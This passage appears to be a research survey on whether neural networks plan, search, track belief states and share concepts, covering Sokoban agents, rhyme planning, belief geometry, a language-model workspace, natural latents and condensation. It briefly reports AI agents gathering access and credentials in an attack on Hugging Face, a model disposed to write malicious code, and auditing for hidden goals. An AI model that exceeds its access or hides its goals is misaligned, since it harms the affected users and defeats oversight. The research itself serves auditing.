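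Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, finds short paths in much the same way. It spreads outwards from the start and stops at the first path that reaches the target, without scoring complete paths. Programmers readily call this a search. The algorithm represents a goal, since it checks whether each square is the target, and the Sokoban network similarly has channels that mark targets. The network meets the 2019 definition if representing the goal counts as having an objective function, but the case is incomplete if the system must calculate a score for each option. The network's architecture also suits grid puzzles unusually well, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

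### Planning ahead in language models

A language model generates one token at a time, and rhyme is a convenient test of whether it prepares for later tokens, because the second line of a couplet must end in a particular sound. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes *forward planning*, in which a representation of the rhyme appears by the end of the first line, from *backward planning*, in which the model chooses the words in between to prepare for the rhyme. A model also plans backward if, when answering a question, it chooses "an" instead of "a" because the coming answer starts with a vowel.

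In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues described planning circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. *What's the plan?* reports parallels in open models, with evidence of implicit planning in 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. It tests for planning by *steering*, which means adding a vector to the model's activations at a chosen point. Steering towards another rhyme changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

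*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds weaker evidence of planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. Steering the versions with 8 to 14 billion parameters changed the final rhyme and also the words before it. But when the researchers gave those new words to an unsteered model, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The new words had not made the new rhyme much more natural, so the study finds no strong backward planning. It notes that the 60% is somewhat inflated because the test included only couplets that the models had originally rhymed correctly.

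*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, probes could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and more clearly in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced activations to see which ones the output depended on. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break, where five attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) accounted for about 90% of the effect. The other models continued to depend on the rhyme word in the first line.

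The different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Steering shows that a model responds to a strong enough signal at some point in the network, but not that it normally relies on a signal there. Ma and Rui's result also shows how misleading a successful probe can be. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

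Even Gemma-3-27B does not meet the 2019 definition on this evidence. Holding a rhyme in advance is a form of planning, but none of these results shows the model comparing several possible endings and keeping the best.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked directly for alternatives. They trained small models on several tasks, compressed their activations into a limited set of codes, and measured the mutual information between codes. In an artificial grammar, a model's processing of the prompt carried information about its later internal states, but this information fell to about a fifth after ten tokens. It lasted much longer when the task was to find a path through a graph. On short paths with two intermediate points, the models' early processing carried more information about the second point than the first, as if they had worked backwards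 from the goal.

Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no intermediate points with them. When a model gave one correct path, the researchers compared how much information its early activations contained about the other correct path and about the decoy. For short paths, the ratio of the first amount to the second was 7.6 in models trained to predict the next token and 6.3 in models trained to predict several tokens. For long paths, the ratios were 1.5 and 1.8.

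The models therefore distinguish an unused solution from a dead end before they produce an answer. This is closer to search than a stored rhyme is, but it isn't enough to meet the 2019 definition. Mutual information doesn't show that the alternative affected the choice, or that the model scored the two paths against each other. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use these numbers only for comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning.

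### Are language models tables of shallow circuits?

LessWrong's index of posts on the *Agent-Structure Problem* lists an essay from March 2026 that describes language models as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that does one job. On this view, a model stores an enormous number of short computations that share neurons, and selects the ones that fit the current text. The calculation above rules out a full table of token sequences but not this kind of table, because each circuit covers many sequences.

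The essay starts with a prediction its author would have made in 2019, that any system as capable as the language models of early 2026 would be an almost uncontrollable optimizer. Instead, the models seemed to try one strategy after another, and their misbehaviour looked opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan. The attack on Hugging Face four months later doesn't fit this description well, because some agents gathered access and credentials for the whole group.

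The essay also offers an extremely speculative guess that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits. If so, thorough safety training might be able to correct or remove nearly all the bad ones. But a reader replied that shallow circuits can combine into any program, just as logic gates can. The searching chess player also consists of simple instructions, none of which searches or has a goal. Checking each circuit separately could therefore miss a dangerous combination.

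Much of the debate concerns memory. A model with 100 layers can perform only about 100 successive rounds of computation before it produces a token, and the essay's author estimates that each token passes on roughly ten bits. A search that needs to remember many partial plans would have trouble passing them on with so few bits per token. Readers pointed out that a model can also use *attention* to read its own internal states from earlier positions in the text. If an early layer computes a decision at one word, later layers can use it at every following word, even if the decision never appears in the text.

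This reply is right about the amount of memory, but it doesn't remove the limit on depth. A layer can use only what lower layers have computed, so a chain of unwritten steps still can't be longer than the number of layers. The Sokoban network doesn't have this limit because it feeds its results back into the same layers, so it can keep extending a path.

Written reasoning gives language models a similar loop. Each token they write becomes input to the network's first layer, so a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 100,000 successive rounds. The essay concedes that long written reasoning may make its whole argument moot. Another reader compared this to human thought, in which crude mechanisms produce each idea but the ideas together accomplish a great deal.

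A model that writes down three plans, considers the consequences of each and chooses the best is searching in the ordinary sense. The 2019 definition requires the search to be internal, so whether the model meets it depends on what counts as part of the system. The network together with its written notes may be an optimizer even if no single pass through the network contains a search. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal. If the search takes place in the notes, an inspector can read it, provided that the notes record the considerations that determine what the model does.

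## Belief states and their geometry in transformers

Researchers who look for plans inside a network have to guess what it might represent. For networks that predict sequences, a theory called *computational mechanics* specifies what a perfect predictor must remember. The theory came out of research on the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

### Causal states

Suppose an observer watches a sequence of symbols and wants to predict the rest. Two pasts h and h′ are equivalent if they give the same predictions about the entire future:

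h ~ h′ exactly when P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for the future. An observer who remembers only the current causal state can therefore predict as well as one who remembers the whole past. An observer who remembers less will predict less well after some pasts, so the causal states are the smallest memory needed to predict as well as possible. Repeated tosses of a fair coin have one causal state, because past tosses don't help to predict future ones.

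A *hidden Markov model* generates a sequence by moving between hidden states and emitting a symbol at each move. An observer who knows the model but sees only the symbols has a *belief state*, a probability for each hidden state. Pasts that lead to the same belief state give the same probabilities for future symbols. If the model has no redundant hidden states, the converse also holds, so each belief state corresponds to exactly one group of pasts that share the same predictions.

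Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Its three hidden states are the three positions in the cycle. Bayes' rule updates the belief η after each symbol x:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another. At first the observer gives each position a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is 1, the fixed 0 cannot have produced it. The fixed 1 always produces a 1 and the random bit does so half the time, so the fixed 1 is twice as likely to be the source. The random bit therefore comes next with probability 2/3, and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. Two more symbols settle the matter:

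| Symbols seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The observer knows the position after at most three symbols. There are seven possible belief states, and the observer passes through some of them. The process needs only three states to generate the sequence, so predicting the sequence takes more memory than generating it.

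### Why the beliefs form a figure

Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state, and the centre for complete ignorance. With four hidden states the figure is a tetrahedron, and the general term is a *simplex*. The seven beliefs in the example are the centre, the three corners and three points on the edges.

Other processes, such as Mess3, give far more complicated geometric figures. Mess3 has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C, with one token matching each state. In the version that Shai and colleagues used, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 at each step, and the process emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85. After seeing A and then B, an observer assigns probabilities of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05 to the states that match A, B and C. After B and then A, the probabilities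 are 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. The observer never becomes certain of the state, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

These beliefs form a fractal. Seeing an A maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself near A's corner, and the other two tokens do the same near theirs. The next token shrinks all three copies again, producing copies within copies.

### Finding the figure in a trained network

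Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, with four layers and a context of ten tokens, to predict the next token in Mess3 sequences. They gave it no information about the hidden states. At each position, a transformer carries a vector called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. In this network the vector had 64 numbers. For every possible input, the researchers recorded this vector, a, and calculated the correct belief, b. They then used linear regression to find the single map b ≈ Wa + c that fitted best.

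The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal. To test whether a regression could find any shape in 64 dimensions, the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and fitted the map again. This time, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. With the beliefs unshuffled, a map fitted to 20% of the data reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually during training.

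In Mess3, however, different beliefs always give different predictions for the next token, so a network that represented only those predictions would look the same as one that represented beliefs. The researchers therefore trained another network on a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between beliefs in the network's representation closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network therefore represented differences between beliefs even when they didn't affect its next prediction.

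The three-position cycle shows why such distinctions are useful. The chance that the next symbol is 1 is one half before any symbols, after 1 then 0, and after 0 then 1. But if the next symbol is 0, the chance of a 1 after that is 2/3 in the first case, 1 in the second and 0 in the third. An observer who treated the three cases as the same could not make these predictions.

This argument applies fully only to a network that must carry its memory forward from step to step. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it could work out the distinction later. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is less obvious. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear figure is therefore an empirical finding about what training produces, not a mathematical necessity.

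The second result is also somewhat less secure than the first. The figure appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers, which gave the regression several times as many inputs. They describe a shuffling test only for Mess3.

### What attention can compute

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, with each update starting from the last. A transformer layer instead processes all positions at once, and its attention mechanism can only add up contributions from earlier tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the best that attention could do under this restriction:

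constrained belief = P(S) + Σ [P(S | z) − P(S)], summed over the tokens z seen so far

Here S is the current hidden state. Each token shifts the belief by the amount it would if it were the only evidence. For two As in the version of Mess3 above, the probability of the first state starts at 0.33, then gains 0.52 from the latest A and 0.44 from the one before. The total is 1.29, which is too large to be a probability, and the correct value is 0.97.

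In a transformer with one layer, the activations just after attention formed a fractal that matched this formula rather than the correct beliefs. The next component, a small feedforward network, turned it into the correct figure. The formula also predicted how attention would fade with distance. In one version of Mess3, each step further back should multiply a token's attention weight by 0.55, and the trained network's weights followed this closely. The work explains how the network computes the belief, in addition to reading the belief from the activations.

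### Worlds with many parts

A single belief about all the parts of a system soon becomes too large to store as the number of parts grows. Ten independent parts with three states each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states, so storing a belief about the joint state takes 59,048 numbers, while storing a separate belief about each part takes only 20 in total.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which of these forms a transformer learns. They ran five processes in parallel and combined the five outputs into a single token, so nothing in the data marked the separate processes. A joint belief about all five would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations, and the five beliefs occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces.

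The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. With this noise, keeping a separate belief about each process loses information. If a token is very unlikely given the belief about one process, the whole token is probably noise, so the network should also give it less weight as evidence about the other four. The networks still settled on about 10 dimensions early in training. When there was a lot of noise, they later used more dimensions and predicted better.

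This preference makes it more plausible that a large model could hold beliefs about a complicated world, but it also means those beliefs may be systematically wrong about how the parts of that world depend on one another. In these experiments, each belief corresponded exactly to a prediction about its process's next output, so the experiments do not add to the evidence that networks keep distinctions irrelevant to predicting the next token.

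### Language models that never trained on the process

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same figures in six ordinary open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a sequence of 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model, without further training. The model had to infer the process from the letters and track the process's hidden state. The researchers used 40 processes and had designed 30 of them themselves, so those 30 were unlikely to appear in any training data.

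Linear maps recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the exact next-token probabilities did. The high R² values call for some caution, because a linear map also recovered much of the belief that the full process would imply when the researchers used sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before. Activations contain a record of recent letters, and a regression can apparently approximate a belief fairly well from that record. Most, but not all, of the full processes did better than this baseline.

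To test whether the models use these beliefs, Balcells and colleagues replaced the activations at the last ten positions with those corresponding to a different belief. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the model's prediction changed to the one the new belief implied, with roughly the accuracy of an unmodified model. Inserting a random belief did not produce the target prediction. But the next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so changing the belief usually changes them too, and the effect could come entirely from the part of the belief that determines them. Whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions is unresolved.

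In all of these experiments the researchers knew the process that generated the data, which nobody does for ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses more realistic data, hiding a variable with eight states in text that otherwise looks natural. A model trained on this text represented a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs. A control model could predict the current state better than chance, but did not track the ideal observer's beliefs.

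*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to search a pretrained model for such figures without knowing the process. A triangle in the activations need not represent a belief. For example, the activations of three features that respond to morning, afternoon and evening scenes could span a triangle even if the model never represented how likely each time of day was. The paper therefore tests whether a position inside the figure predicts more than the best single feature does.

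### Beliefs about the world, the agent or both

An agent's actions affect what it observes, so there is more than one process to predict. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) define separate causal states for three tasks: predicting observations given any possible actions, predicting the agent's actions given any possible observations, and predicting the sequence of actions and observations that actually occurs.

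Their example is a hidden bit that an agent can either hold fixed or reset with a coin toss. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. While the bit is held, each matching reading makes an observer more confident of its value, but never certain. A model that covers every possible series of actions therefore needs infinitely many states to represent the observer's possible beliefs. But if the agent always resets the bit after one or two holds, only finitely many of these beliefs occur, and a finite model is enough for prediction.

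A network trained only on this agent's experience could predict perfectly without representing what a hundred holds would do. An investigator therefore needs to establish which actions an internal state covers before treating it as a world model. The theorems about general agents concern the effects of any action the agent might take, and predicting those requires more than predicting its usual routine.

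None of these models describes a goal. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that avoids it need the same beliefs about where the cheese is. A model of each mouse's actions would predict that they move differently, but it would not identify what either mouse was trying to achieve.

### A workspace inside language models

Belief geometry describes what information a network holds, but not which parts of the network can use it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) investigates this second question in Anthropic's Claude models, using *global workspace theory* from neuroscience. The theory holds that the brain consists of many specialised processors that work mostly in parallel and outside awareness. In this theory, information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity,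 which broadcasts it to many of those processors.

For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand prompts to separate the model's general tendency to produce a word from the word's role in one text. They treated the few word directions that were strongly active at any moment, typically about 25, as the contents of a possible workspace.

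These contents affect reasoning as well as speech. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The same kind of replacement produced the predicted answer in 70% of 50 similar prompts.

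The researchers also built representations of such intermediate ideas by a separate method and split each into a workspace part and a remainder. The workspace part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they prevented the remainder from acting through the workspace, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6% of trials.

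Other processing doesn't depend on the workspace. After reading a Spanish passage, the model named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace changed the answer to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, however, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have had the language available in some other form. Suppressing the most active word directions reduced accuracy to almost zero on questions with a hidden intermediate step, but barely affected tasks such as classifying sentiment.

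This is good evidence that a small set of representations has a special role in reasoning. The evidence that the model broadcasts them widely is weaker. When the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, the answer changed as predicted in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger intervention. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so some failures may be due to the method.

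The resemblance to the brain is also incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate processors, and information moves from lower layers to higher ones instead of looping back. They take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

The workspace may help an auditor looking for hidden goals. In a model disposed to write malicious code, the active words included "secretly" and "trick". But an active word doesn't specify which outcomes a system prefers or how far it would go to bring them about. "Trick" could be active because the model is planning a deception or because it has noticed one.

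## Concepts that different minds must share: natural latents and condensation

An instruction such as "keep the patients healthy" states a goal in human concepts. An AI system can pursue this goal only if something in its model of the world corresponds to patients and to health. An auditor who reads a goal from the system's internals must translate it into human concepts. Levine points out that extracting an agent's world model raises the same problem. The extracted model's *latent variables*, unobserved quantities that explain what the agent observes, may not match any human concept.

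According to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, a solution could let engineers use an AI's concepts to inspect its safety. It might also let them find the component that acts as the AI's utility function and replace it with the user's values, expressed in concepts the AI already has.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the worry that two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) answer in *Natural Latents* that concepts seem to converge in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing it. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that guarantee this convergence.

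### Natural latents

Suppose the data have two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two distant regions of a gas. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known.
- Redundancy: either part alone determines Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. A sample from either region reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the motion of molecules in one region gives almost no further information about the other. The mediation error is the remaining mutual information, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), and the redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂).

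A biased coin shows how the approximation works. Its bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and someone flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. Either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias of a nearly fair coin to within about 0.016 (one standard deviation), so redundancy holds approximately.

Measuring the error in bits requires rounding, because no finite number of flips determines a real number exactly. Divide the range of possible biases into tenths (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, and so on), and let Λ be the tenth that contains the bias. One batch then leaves an average of about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about Λ, mostly from biases near a boundary. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and about 1 bit of this remains once Λ is known. Finer intervals reduce the mediation error but increase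 the redundancy error. Longer batches have the same trade-off, but they share more information, so the errors are smaller relative to the information shared.

Wentworth and Lorell also calculate the errors for a different variable, whether most of the flips in the first batch were heads. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, because the batches rarely disagree unless the coin is nearly fair. But the variable fails mediation badly, since the batches still share about 2.9 bits of information once the majority is known. Coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time both produce a majority of heads, so the majority doesn't distinguish between them.

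Some data have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two parts are independent given that common value. Suppose the mouse's box contains cheese half the time, and the smell is right 80% of the time. Either smell can occur whether the box is full or empty, so a function of the contents always equals a function of the smell only if both functions are constant. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.28 bits, which is all the information the smell carries about the contents. Using the contents as the latent gives perfect mediation but a redundancy error of 0.72 bits. If X₁ and X₂ were instead two sets of fifty independent sniffs at the same box, either set would almost certainly reveal the contents, which would then be very nearly a natural latent.

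### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

We can see why a natural latent is enough by fixing a value of Bob's latent. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Alice's latent, so they always equal each other. Independent variables can always be equal only if they are constant, so each value of Bob's latent allows only one value of Alice's.

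The converse holds because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. Once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂, so mediation holds. Bob could equally use X₂. If Alice's latent must be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_B) + H(Λ_A | X₁) + H(Λ_A | X₂)

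In the coin example, let Bob's latent be the bias and Alice's be the majority in the first batch. The majority isn't natural, but this direction of the theorem only requires it to be redundant. The first two terms are zero and the third is 0.058 bits, so knowing the bias leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits. With more than two parts, Wentworth and Lorell's bound grows with the number of parts, so they recommend grouping observations into a few large parts.

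If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are. The theorem guarantees that this function exists, but not that anyone can find or compute it. If Bob's latent were an encrypted copy of X₁, Alice's latent would still be a function of it, but nobody without the key could compute Alice's latent from it. Wentworth and Lorell accept that two agents who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to which latents. An auditor looking for a concept in a network likewise has to find out which activations represent it.

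### Condensation

A natural latent is one variable shared by all the parts of the data, but most concepts concern only some parts of the world. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, describes a whole system of concepts. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* by imagining an information desk. Each notebook at the desk is labelled with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk must fetch every notebook labelled with any of them. The aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched, regardless of how much is stored.

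In the mathematical version, the questions are given variables X₁ to Xₙ. A system of concepts has a latent variable Y_S for each set S of given variables, although most can be empty. Anyone who knows all the latents whose labels include i must be able to reconstruct Xᵢ. The cost of a question about a group A of variables is

cost(A) = Σ H(Y_S | all latents whose labels strictly contain S), summed over every S that overlaps A

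The entropies are conditional because the clerk always fetches the more general notebooks along with the specific ones, and can use the general ones to decode the rest. Their sum can't be lower than H(X_A), the entropy of the answers. If it equals H(X_A) for every group A, the system is a *perfect condensation*.

Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and further coins pick each of three words from two that fit the topic. The table compares the costs of three ways to file this information, in bits:

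| System of concepts | Question about one word | About two words | About all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic shared, remaining choices separate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Filing the words separately stores the topic three times. The single notebook is as short as compression can make it, but the clerk must fetch all of it to answer a question about one word. Only the third system is a perfect condensation. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski (2026) calls its advantage local relevance, because small pieces of the information are enough to answer typical questions.

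Eisenstat's main result is that two perfect condensations of the same variables must correspond. For any set S, the latents labelled with S or a set containing it in one condensation are together a function of the matching group in the other, and vice versa. The correspondence is between groups because two condensations may divide the same information differently between general and specific concepts. If both condensations are only approximately perfect, the correspondence is approximate too, and some information may move to neighbouring labels.

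The translation theorem requires a natural latent from Alice but only mediation from Bob, whereas condensation requires both agents to organise their concepts nearly as well as possible. In return, condensation matches whole systems of concepts, including what is specific to a single variable. A natural latent always gives a condensation, with that latent labelled for every variable and the remaining details kept separately. Perfect condensation also requires a form of redundancy, in that each shared latent must be recoverable from any one of the variables in its label.

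That requirement is strict, and some sets of variables have no perfect condensation. One example is two random bits and a third bit that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Any two of the three are independent, so no nonconstant latent can be recovered from each of them alone. Each bit therefore needs its own notebook, and answering a question about all three requires reading 3 bits, although the answers have a joint entropy of only 2 bits.

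In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) proposes a weaker version in which a latent need only be recoverable from a large enough group of variables. In his example, the latents are the biases of many dice, and each observation is the sum of rolls of a few of them. One sum gives little information about any single die, but many sums reveal its bias. He expects the latents in two such systems to match one to one if the labels of different latents are sufficiently distinct. Otherwise, a few latents in one system determine each latent in the other. Visual scenes are harder, because the overall shape of a tree and the shape of a large branch depend on many of the same points.

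Demski mainly criticizes condensation for ignoring how much computation is needed and for its artificial rule for fetching notebooks. If the clerk could use a general notebook to look up which others to fetch, then, since storage isn't penalized, the most efficient system would have a separate notebook for every possible question, each containing a complete answer. That system would have no shared concepts. The correspondence result therefore depends on an assumption about how minds retrieve information, and it isn't clear that brains or neural networks satisfy it.

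### A first test on networks

Kirchner used the condensation cost to compare methods for finding concepts in language models. A *sparse autoencoder* describes a network's activations with many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Principal component analysis* finds the directions in which activations vary most. On artificial data with seven planted yes-or-no concepts, the autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible reduction in this cost. On the openings of children's stories, it also did better than principal components and random directions in both a small transformer and GPT-2.

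The ranking reversed when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared first. The autoencoder's best features each detected one word, such as "gym" or "pen", while each principal component divided the 50 words into two broad groups. The broad groups conveyed more information when only four features were allowed. The cost therefore seems to be a useful measure of whether a method suits the form of the concepts in the data. But Kirchner has not tested the theory's main claim, that two systems with low costs contain the same concepts.

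### Do separately trained networks converge?

More direct evidence about convergence comes from tests of the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that increasingly capable networks converge towards a shared model of reality, even when they train on different kinds of data. In one test, researchers take a set of captioned pictures and find, for each picture, the k others that a vision model represents most similarly. They do the same for the captions with a language model, then count how many of the neighbours match. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap grows as the models become more capable.

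Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that network size can inflate some similarity scores. For global measures, which compare all the distances in a dataset, chance similarity grows with a network's width relative to the number of samples. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match among them tends to be higher by chance. The researchers estimated these effects by randomly shuffling which caption went with which picture. After they corrected for chance, the growth in global similarity largely disappeared, but the overlap between neighbours remained. They conclude that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart things are.

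The correction may itself hide a trend. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) corrected the best match across layers for the LLaMA-1 family of language models, and the trend with model size changed from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected global measure kept the sign of its trend. They consider global convergence an open question.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) reports that a global structure does converge. It compares *minimum spanning trees*, which connect all the items in a dataset using links with the shortest possible total length. But Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one.

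*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence also fits a weaker claim, that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Information that networks share may still have little effect on their behaviour. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a classifier that predicted whether one language model's answers were correct had 66% accuracy when transferred to other models, but removing the information it used changed at most 5.5% of predictions.

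None of these experiments tests the translation theorem. Overlap between neighbours is an average over a dataset, so it can be high even if one network lacks a concept that the other has. Language models also learn from human writing, so their similarity to people may not extend to a system that learns in some other way.

### Are human values among the shared concepts?

The theorems cover concepts that leave traces in many separate places. Human values might not do this, although some aspects of them probably do. For example, people discuss fairness in millions of documents. If either half of a large library is enough to learn how they use the word, its use satisfies redundancy. A preference that a person keeps for decades may also qualify. Wentworth and Lorell argue that if a system preserves one component over a long period while scrambling the rest, that component is approximately natural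 between the earlier and later states.

These examples concern what people call fair or consistently choose, which may differ from what they would endorse after careful reflection. If the outcome of reflection depended on which arguments a person heard first, no record of the person today would determine that outcome, and redundancy would fail. An AI that shares a concept also need not care about it, so engineers would still have to find the concept and make it part of the AI's goal.

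Another problem is that the theorem's errors are averages over the situations the agents expect. If Alice and Bob disagree about whether something is harmful in one case in a thousand, the error is small, at most about 0.011 bits, but a powerful optimizer may seek out those cases. In the results of Cross and colleagues, a value function that was wrong about a single state could be catastrophic. A translation good enough for conversation may therefore not be good enough to specify a goal.

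A commenter on Demski's review doubts that such methods are relevant to values, because almost everything of value in the distant future may be abstract computation. Another replies that the same problems would arise inside the computation. That is a fair answer to the claim that concepts would stop mattering, but it doesn't show that present concepts would still apply. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which develops a separate account of concepts from algorithmic information theory, emphasises that concepts split and merge as experience accumulates.

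The concept of a mother is an example. Until the late twentieth century, the woman who supplied the egg was always the woman who gave birth, so two agents could agree on every case they had seen. Surrogacy separated the two roles, and the earlier cases didn't determine which woman the word should refer to.
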